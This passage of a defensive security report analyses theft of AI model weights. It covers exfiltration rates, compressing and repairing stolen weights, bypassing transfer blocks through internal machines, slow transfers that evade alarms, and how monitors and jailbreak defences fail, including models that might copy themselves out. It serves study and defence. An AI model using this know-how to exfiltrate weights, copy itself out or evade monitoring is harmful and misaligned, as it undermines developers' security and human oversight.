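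A provider can also use the formula to limit how much data a thief can get out per day. If p is 1% and the provider wants a 99% chance of catching the thief in time, the theft has to last at least 458 days. The daily limit is then 273 MB if the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, or 44 MB if the thief can compress them 100-fold.

### What makes the biggest difference

Brown and colleagues based their own estimates on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed an attacker with up to 200,000 accounts and a usable share of up to 10%. The times below follow from those upper limits.

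| What an average user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image per user speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the machines that produce and send images, speech and video. The servers that hold the weights would then need only a low-bandwidth connection for text.

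The assumed number of accounts is high, which favors the attacker. With about 24,000 accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, the text-only theft would take over four years even after 32-fold compression.

A cap on total outgoing traffic protects a gated service better than a popular public one. If 100 million people each receive 10 pages of text a day from a public service, it sends out about 3 TB daily, nearly as much data as the whole model. The cap can't go below that without cutting customers off, so the provider has to rely on inspecting the answers. A gated service with 1,000 users receiving the same amount each would send out only 30 MB a day. Security teams that scan large programs would need more, but the provider could still set a very low cap. The cap helps less with Mythos 5.2, because a thief could take the same underlying model from the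 servers behind the public Fable 5.2.

Egress limits are almost useless for small biological tools. Under a limit of 500 MB a day, an intruder could copy out RoseTTAFold's weights in about one day without compressing them. A laboratory that hosts a tool like this has to stop the intruder from reading the weights.

The formula also makes detection look more reliable than it is, because it treats every day as an independent chance to catch the thief. Monitoring that can't detect the thief's method will miss it every day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring can't detect the method and a 50% chance that it has a 2% chance of catching the thief each day. The average is still 1% a day, but the chance that a 250-day theft succeeds rises from 8% to about 50%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as leaving out the extra risk an attacker takes by being more active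 and the computing that compression requires on the compromised server, which someone might notice.

### How far a model can shrink

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, and good methods shrink them about fourfold without much loss. These methods can't go much further because the model has to answer quickly. A thief can accept a slow and expensive repair after the theft, so Brown and colleagues tested how small the weights could get if they could be repaired later.

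Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest match from a shared list. The rebuilt weights are approximate, so the researchers trained the model further to restore its performance. They tested it on two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models and compared it with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that must still run efficiently. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%. The compression ratios assume the original model uses 16 bits per parameter.

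| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
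| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but it works out at about 14-fold. The repair training used a billion tokens, around 0.01% of what Alibaba used to train the model. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training, no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

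The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3.01 bits the new method was no better than AQLM. The larger model got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the worse results.

The claim that a thief could reach 100-fold compression rests instead on how far the compressed weights were from the originals. Brown and colleagues measured this error and found that it tended to be lower in larger models. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it remained very small down to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression. But they didn't have the resources to test that model's answers, so nobody knows whether it would still work after compression. The highest compression with a measured score is 28-fold, on a small model whose score fell by eight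 points.

A cautious provider should therefore plan for the possibility of the 40-day theft in the first example, though the 250-day one is closer to what the experiments support. Even 250 days may be too low an estimate, because many providers already store weights at lower precision to save memory. If the 2 TB file uses 8 bits per parameter, reducing it to 1.15 bits is only 7-fold compression, and the theft takes 575 days. Hacking also takes long chains of correct steps, so a small loss on an exam after compression might mean a larger loss in the ability the thief wants.

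### Making the weights harder to remove

Besides egress limits, Brown and colleagues tried two ways of changing the weights. The first was to train a model so its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% harder, which would extend a 250-day theft by at most 25 days.

The other method changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But an attacker can largely reverse the changes. In a test on one layer of a small model, the researchers quickly recovered useful weights, though reassembling a whole model was much harder. The method may slow a thief down, but a provider shouldn't rely on it.

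A more promising idea is to leave less room for hidden data in the answers. Anthropic's roadmap describes a prototype, running on live traffic, that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. If an answer is what the model would have produced anyway, an intruder can have hidden little data in it. This lowers s in the formula. Halving s doubles the time a theft takes, as halving the traffic would, but customers notice no difference.

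Anthropic presents the check as a way to protect the integrity of the model's output, and hasn't published results on how much hidden data it would stop. While building the check, the company began signing all its internal token traffic to detect any alteration. The signatures have already exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

### Watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in the weights. It doesn't prevent theft, but if the weights turn up on another company's servers or on a public website, the provider can use the watermark to work out which data centre they came from and when. The provider can then repair the breach and has evidence for a lawsuit.

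Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit label over many weights in one layer of a model. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens and could still read the label without error.

The paper calls watermarks cheap and effective, but its evidence that they are effective is narrow. It did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. Compressing the weights to about one bit each changes them far more than a short fine-tuning run does, and could easily destroy the watermark by accident. The provider also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a spy agency keeps them to itself. Watermarks are most useful against a thief who publishes or sells the model.

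### Protected hardware

Confidential computing shields memory from the host machine's administrators and encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerator. An intruder who takes over the host but not the protected area should get nothing useful.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) summarise its drawbacks in *CloakLM*. Earlier studies they cite found that it makes answers roughly 10–20% slower, and they say that most models run without it. The weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, behind access controls, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long, so someone with physical access to the chip might still read them. When a model runs on several machines, a single unprotected one breaks the protection for the whole group. The researchers propose a defence of their own, so they have some reason to dwell on these weaknesses, but they present the two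 defences as complementary.

Confidential computing is a strong defence against a dishonest cloud administrator or an escape from a neighbouring container, but a weaker one against a bug in the inference server. The serving software has to run inside the protected area, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that software is inside too, and no hardware can prevent this.

Experts still consider confidential computing important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which engineers would still have to design, came eighth.

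### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a defence that makes stolen memory hard to interpret. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long unbroken blocks of memory and in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can reconstruct the model. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory at random, and only the serving software knows where each piece is. It also fills the connection between the processor and the accelerator with harmless traffic, which leaves a thief less bandwidth for copying.

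The researchers tried to rebuild models from memory copies by testing different arrangements of the pieces. In about eight hours, they could rebuild a model of up to 11 gigabytes (GB) without CloakLM, but they found that rebuilding even 64 MB was infeasible with it. The harmless traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. CloakLM added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to a model's loading time, but the researchers measured no slowdown in the model's answers.

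An eight-minute delay is useful only if someone can react within that time. The scattering is therefore more valuable, though a better way to reassemble the pieces might defeat it, and Jain and colleagues expect attackers to adapt.

CloakLM's more serious limit is that it assumes the server itself is safe. It defends against a neighbouring machine, another accelerator on the same internal network or a device attached to the hardware. An intruder who controls the serving software can see the map of where every piece is, so CloakLM wouldn't stop the attacker Brown and colleagues describe.

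| Defence | What it does against theft | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows the transfer and makes it stand out | Work to map all outgoing traffic, and some risk of blocking customers | Small models, and slow transfers that no alarm detects |
| Checking outputs against the weights | Leaves less room for hidden data | Extra computing | No published test against theft |
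| Watermark | Identifies a stolen copy afterwards | A tenth of a second per layer | No test against deliberate removal, and no use if the thief hides the copy |
| Protected hardware | Keeps the host's administrators from reading the weights | Answers about 10–20% slower | Flaws in the serving software, physical access, one unprotected machine |
| CloakLM | Makes copied memory hard to reassemble | About 1.1 seconds per gigabyte at loading | An intruder on the server itself |

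For a large gated language model, egress limits should come first, because they still work after the other barriers have failed. For a small biological tool, protected hardware is more useful than egress limits. Watermarks are easy enough to add to either kind of model.

### Timing the alarm with dummy data

An assumed-breach test can measure these defences without putting the weights at risk. The company gives the testers control of an inference server and a folder of random data with the same size, format and permissions as the weights. It also sets up its own machine outside the network to receive the data. The testers try to move the folder there, and the monitoring team doesn't know about the test.

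The testers record how fast the data left, when the first alarm went off, when someone stopped the transfer and how much had left by then. The company should compare that last figure with the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief. For a 2 TB model, this is 125 GB if the company assumes 16-fold compression, and 20 GB if it assumes 100-fold. A test might produce these invented results:

| Transfer | Speed | First alarm | Stopped | Data out | Share of a 20 GB copy |
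|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the internet | Blocked | At once | At once | None | 0% |
| Through another internal machine with looser limits | 10 GB an hour | After 20 minutes | After 45 minutes | 7.5 GB | 38% |
| Slowly, below the limit | 500 MB a day | None in 28 days | When the test ended | 14 GB | 70% |

The block on direct transfers works, but a thief can bypass it through the internal machine. If the alarm had gone off at night and staff had taken two hours to respond, the thief would have obtained all 20 GB. The company should apply the same limit to every machine the inference server can reach. Brown and colleagues also recommend limiting transfers between internal systems.

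The slow transfer is the worst result, since a real thief would have finished 12 days later. The 28 days without an alarm are also weak evidence of the daily chance of detection. If that chance were 1%, the probability of no alarm in 28 days would be 75%, and even at 10% it would be 5%. Repeating the test for months would be expensive, so it makes more sense to find out which alarm should have gone off, fix it and run the same transfer again.

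The testers should know the limits from the start, to make up for having little time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) likewise recommends giving a red team extra advantages. Its recommendation concerns tests of safeguards against misuse, but the argument applies equally to theft.

Two-person approval needs a separate test. Using one employee's account, the testers request the dummy folder, try to approve their own request, and check whether an old permission still works after it should have expired. They should also test exceptions, especially any emergency procedure that skips the second person. Anthropic's 2025 report listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps. Shah and colleagues suggest letting engineers do their ordinary work through fixed interfaces, so that few people can ever reach the weights alone.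 If a developer does this, the testers should test each of those interfaces too.

To test protected hardware, the company can load a marker code into the accelerator's memory and give the testers an administrator's account on the host. If they can read the code, the protection has failed. They should also add an unprotected machine to the group and check that the system does not send it any weights. To test a watermark, the company can add it to a harmless model, compress and repair the model, and check whether the watermark is still readable.

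Companies have little guidance on how demanding such tests should be. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among all priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing, as the paper discloses.

Each cloud partner that serves the model also holds a copy of the weights. Anthropic's 2025 report says that partners must have equivalent controls, including penetration tests. The dummy transfer should also be run from a partner's servers, because the partner may have different alarms and a different team watching them.

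## What a passed test proves, and what rules require

When testers have tried every attack described so far without success, the provider can justifiably tell its customers that the model is secure only if the testers were as capable as the attackers it expects, the scope included every path to the model, nothing important has changed since the test, and the report is complete.

A failed test proves that there is a way in. A passed test only makes one less likely, and how much less depends on how many of an attacker's options the testers could have found. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 40% chance of containing a weakness that a criminal group could use, and that the testers would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

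(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) = 17%

Now suppose the provider is worried about a foreign intelligence agency, and the testers would find only 20% of the weaknesses the agency could use. Starting from the same 40%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 35%.

### Whether the testers matched the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the protection needed against each. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to a model's weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

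Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond amateurs, criminal groups and insiders but within reach of states. Commercial testers will rarely have the means to try these eight, so a clean report is no evidence that a system resists them.

Testers also have far less time than a serious attacker. Four testers working for four weeks put in 16 person-weeks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, defines the non-state outside attacker that a company should plan for as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Over four months they would put in about 170 person-weeks, more than ten times as much as the testers. RAND's strongest class of attacker is roughly a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In two years they would put in 104,000 person-weeks,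 6,500 times as much as the testers. Diagrams, source code and a starting account save the testers a lot of time, but not enough to make up the difference.

States also know about unreported software flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone else. A fully patched server will stop testers who know only the published flaws, but it may not stop an intelligence agency. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches, presumably after passing many security tests.

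RAND assumes that the attacker will get through some of the defences. It recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails. This is much stricter than checking only whether the testers reached the weights, because it can find a broken layer even when the next one stops them.

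If each layer of defense has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all of them fail is 4% with two layers and 0.16% with four. But layers often share an administrator, a login system or an operating system. If there is a 1% chance that one mistake defeats every layer, adding more layers can't reduce the risk below 1%. Testers should therefore look for anything the layers have in common.

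RAND's classes also date from 2024 and measure attackers by how many people and how much money they have. AI agents have since taken over a hardened simulated network for a few hundred dollars a run, so a small group may now be able to do what once required a large one. A provider that relies on the 2024 classes should at least give its testers the best agents available.

### What a short test can show at each level

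The table's third column gives the main kinds of testing that RAND recommends at each level, and each level includes the testing from the levels below it. RAND offers its lists as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The last column is a judgement about four commercial testers working for four weeks.

| Level | Attacker | Testing that RAND recommends | What the short test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
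| SL1 | Amateurs | An internal review at least once a year | A pass is strong evidence |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | An outside review and penetration test, and a bug bounty | A pass is good evidence about outsiders, but RAND leaves insiders out of this level |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, attempts to enter buildings, and a well-funded elite team with source code and employee logins | Some defences withstood some attacks |
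| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Constant attempts to move data out of the weights' enclosure, and a team with experience against intelligence agencies | A failure is informative, but a pass means little |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | A permanent team searching for unknown flaws | A failure rules the level out, but a pass can't confirm it |

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and it expected companies to need help from the national security community.

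RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic. It proposes a data centre with strictly separated parts, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematically verified rules for communication between the parts. The researchers think developers could build one today with proven technology. However, its software would be fixed, its connections limited and physical access restricted, so they recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its model often and serves thousands of customers could hardly work within these limits. The researchers also recommend starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so no finished centre has yet withstood an attack.

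Some requirements are easier to check by inspection than by attack. For example, RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. An auditor can count those people from the access records, but testers who fail to take over any of their accounts don't learn how many people have that access.

### Paths outside the scope

Attackers can target systems that aren't listed in the testers' contract. RAND groups 38 attack vectors into nine categories, and most network penetration tests cover only some of them.

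| Category | Attack vectors | Does a typical network test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Yes |
| Breaking the access control system itself | 4 | Partly |
| Bypassing the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy | 3 | Partly |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as extraction and distillation | 5 | Only if the contract mentions them |
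| Reaching isolated networks, or picking up signals that equipment gives off | 3 | Rarely |
| Physical access, from planted devices to military takeover | 7 | Rarely |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Rarely |
| Bribery, extortion and planted employees | 5 | Rarely |

The first four categories contain 15 of the 38 vectors, so a test that covered all of them would still leave out 23. The count exaggerates the gap, because stolen credentials are far more common than armed break-ins. But strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a bribed engineer can get around even an excellent firewall.

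A provider can overlook a path, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms, or know about one but be unable to observe it easily. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs in Amazon's classified clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance, but Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model. Someone else has to test and monitor a path like that.

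The best remedy is to let outside reviewers question the scope before the test begins, and to give them the contracts and supplier list as well as the network diagram. They can also check the scope by tracing where the model's weights are stored. Under the EU Code, companies keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights. If the reviewers find an unregistered copy, they have found a path to the weights that the scope left out.

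Bug bounties help because participants don't start with the provider's idea of what it owns, so they may find a server that the company has forgotten. But most of them see only the public side of the service, and they may have better offers elsewhere. RAND cites estimates of around $500,000 for a flaw that gives control of the Chrome browser. A month without reports may mean that the system is strong, or that the rewards are too small to attract skilled people.

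Testing employees is harder. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company can test whether its staff would report such behaviour by having its security team approach some of them with suspicious requests, but it can't run a realistic test of whether a particular engineer would accept a large bribe.

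Passing the test also doesn't show that secrets other than the weights are safe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 attack vectors against a company's knowledge of how to build and train its models. Some of that knowledge can be shared in a short conversation or read off a screen, so limits on outgoing data can't protect it. A rival with enough computing power could use it to build a similar model without stealing anything from the serving stack.

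### Changes after the test

A penetration test shows only how secure a system was during the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider makes ten changes a week and each has a 0.5% chance of opening a serious gap. Without further testing, the chance that at least one gap has appeared is 18% after four weeks and 93% after a year. At that rate, an annual test would probably be out of date for most of the year.

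The provider can't avoid this by leaving the system unchanged after a successful test, because it would soon be running software with known flaws. At SL3, RAND recommends installing critical security updates on production systems within seven days.

Continuous testing can catch many of the changes. RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all security-critical software and frequently comparing it with what is actually running. A difference may come from an intrusion or a mistake, but either needs fixing. At SL4, RAND also suggests placing a program beside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself out and contact a machine on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed, and the provider finds out without waiting for the next penetration test.

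These checks test for specific failures that someone anticipated. After a large change, such as a new inference server or a new cloud partner, the provider still needs people or capable agents to look for new combinations of weaknesses.

The system that testers attack may also differ from the one customers use. Zhou and colleagues describe more than 3,000 hours of failed attempts to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters. The developers then made an improved version that caused fewer problems in normal use. Its filters increased refusals of production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours are strong evidence about the prototype but only indirect evidence about the improved version, because a change that lets through more harmless requests may also let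 through more harmful ones.

### How rarely researchers test defences on live services

Published research has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies, of which 70 attacked or measured services and 50 were about defences. Forty-five of the attack or measurement studies (64%) included a production service, but only 15 of the defence studies (30%) did.

The difference arises partly because a researcher can attack a commercial service with an ordinary account, but usually needs the provider's help to install a defence there. A provider that chooses a defence from the literature will therefore often be the first to find out how it performs in a real service, with old interfaces, impatient users and heavy traffic. The difference doesn't show that the defences would fail under those conditions.

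The reviewers also checked whether researchers had used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Of 20 defences meant to keep a model within its rules, five had been fully tested this way, seven partially and eight not at all. One team later used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve defences it tried, with success rates above 90% against most. The original tests of most of the twelve had reported success rates near zero.

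Those twelve defences had all passed a test, but against a weaker attacker than the one who came later. The same can happen with a server if the testers run a standard set of attacks and never study its defences.

Only seven of the 120 studies examined more than one layer of a service, and none tested how defences in different layers work together. This is a serious gap for gated models, which need filters, access checks and memory protection to all work at once.

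Zhou and colleagues left general cloud security out of their review, so their figures don't cover ordinary penetration tests of gateways and storage. They reviewed only a representative sample of the much larger literature on defences of model behaviour. Two reviewers independently coded a quarter of the studies, and they agreed least often on whether a test was adaptive.

### Whether the report is complete

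The provider chooses the testers, pays them and decides who sees their report. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its findings, or to accept a scope that omits a system likely to embarrass the provider. Even an honest report may reach customers only as a one-page summary that doesn't mention what the test excluded.

A provider also has good reasons for secrecy, because a full report would help an attacker. Anthropic removed a whole appendix and part of a note about two-person approval from its February report, citing public safety. The report's section on protecting the weights lists ten controls, including allowing only company-approved software to run on employees' devices and keeping systems of different sensitivity on separate networks, but it gives no results from tests of these controls.

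The same report shows that a company can publish informative test results that outsiders could not easily use to break in. Anthropic uses an AI model to monitor what its coding agents do inside the company. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In three others, it caught all 37 attacks, 98% of 46, and all 5. Anthropic also admits that employees' own checks of their agents' commands are weak, partly because employees almost never find anything malicious and so stop paying attention.

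A provider could publish similar facts about a penetration test: the dates, the testers' names, what access they started with, the number of findings at each severity level, and how many of the fixes passed a retest. It should also say which kinds of system the test excluded, though perhaps not the specific machines. Customers could then distinguish a month of informed testing from an afternoon of automated scanning.

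Outside reviewers are more credible if they don't depend on the provider. The European Commission's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone with financial, operational or management ties to the provider and requires that reviewers be free to reach their own conclusions. A small firm that gets most of its income from one AI company would have trouble meeting that definition.

### What European rules require

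The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Zhou and colleagues summarise Article 55 as requiring adversarial testing and cybersecurity protection. The testing requirement applies to the model's behaviour. Providers must also protect the servers, but the Act doesn't specify how to test them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

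The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. In its security commitment, a company sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and the ten-person group described above. It then applies the measures in Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives:

- General security includes strong logins, email filtering, rules for removable storage and regular software updates.
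- To protect the weights, a company registers every copy, encrypts stored copies and uses confidential computing "as appropriate".
- It reviews any software that can reach the weights, and checks at least every six months who has permission to use that software.
- Against insiders, it carries out background checks and isolates models that might copy themselves out.
- To check that all this works, it uses outside reviews, frequent red-teaming, bug bounties and tests of employees' integrity.

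Most of the duties to test are conditional. A company needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the Code sets no minimum length or frequency for the red-teaming. The rules for testing the model's behaviour are far more specific. They describe the qualifications evaluators should have, suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and require outside evaluators in most cases. A company could therefore follow the Code with a thorough outside evaluation of its model and a much lighter simulated attack on its servers.

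The commitment sensibly doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from it. The extra duties also cover only general-purpose models, and the usual threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations in training. They usually don't apply to a laboratory that hosts a small but dangerous biological tool.

The Code is stricter about telling the regulator. Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report that explains its security goal and how it meets that goal. The Commission names RAND's work on model weights as guidance for comparison. The report also includes any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company may redact the report only if national security law requires it, and normally updates it at least every six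 months for its most capable models.

If someone steals a model's weights, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning about it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The public gets much less information, because a company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. A customer may therefore never learn whether anyone has attacked the servers.

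### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and use outside assessors. But it doesn't require a penetration test, so a developer that described only modest security would comply as long as it did what it described.

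Developers can leave out details that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, so most makers of biological tools are exempt from these duties too.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the law would not require a developer to report the theft of a complete model if the thief then used it quietly.

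### What the companies promise

Company policies go further in some respects, but the companies can change them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the security controls that each tier of model needed. Anthropic dropped these lists in version 3 because it found them too rigid. It now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its security as well as its models. This tells outsiders more about what the company is doing, but leaves them with fewer specific requirements to hold it to.

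The February report says its protections do not cover the most capable states and insiders because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that an SL3 system should stop, so Anthropic was not claiming full SL3 protection.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 seems low for a gated hacking model, because RAND excludes insiders from the threats that level covers, yet calls them one of the biggest risks to a system secured at that level.

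The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included regular audits by outside firms among its security controls, with public summaries of the findings. Of the three companies' policies, this came closest to a promise to both test and publish, though a summary can be very short.

| Rule or policy | Does it call for tests of the servers? | What does the public get? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not explicitly, though it requires adequate protection | No security test results |
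| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with conditions and no minimum length | A summary, where necessary |
| California's law | No | A description of security practices |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | The February report lists controls without test results | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Indirectly, since RAND's SL2 includes an outside penetration test | The recommended security level |
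| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes, through outside audits | Summaries of audit findings |

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model handled a request. So even a customer who has read an excellent test report must trust that the tested system is the one answering.

### The public record on weight theft

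The second International AI Safety Report found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one since. Anthropic found that the contractors who misused Mythos Preview had not taken its weights.

Models have also leaked in ways that a penetration test of the developer's servers would not have prevented. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023 and that soon appeared online. The second was a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer had already allowed the weights to leave its servers.

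The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and published it or sold it widely, because someone would probably have recognised it, but it is weak evidence that no spies have stolen one and kept it to themselves. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of its national security experts added that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If discovery takes three years on average and is equally likely at any time, a theft has a 72% chance of remaining undiscovered after one year.

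The public may not learn of a theft even if the company discovers it. In Europe, the company would report it to the AI Office, which treats such reports as confidential. In California, the company would not have to report it unless someone was hurt.
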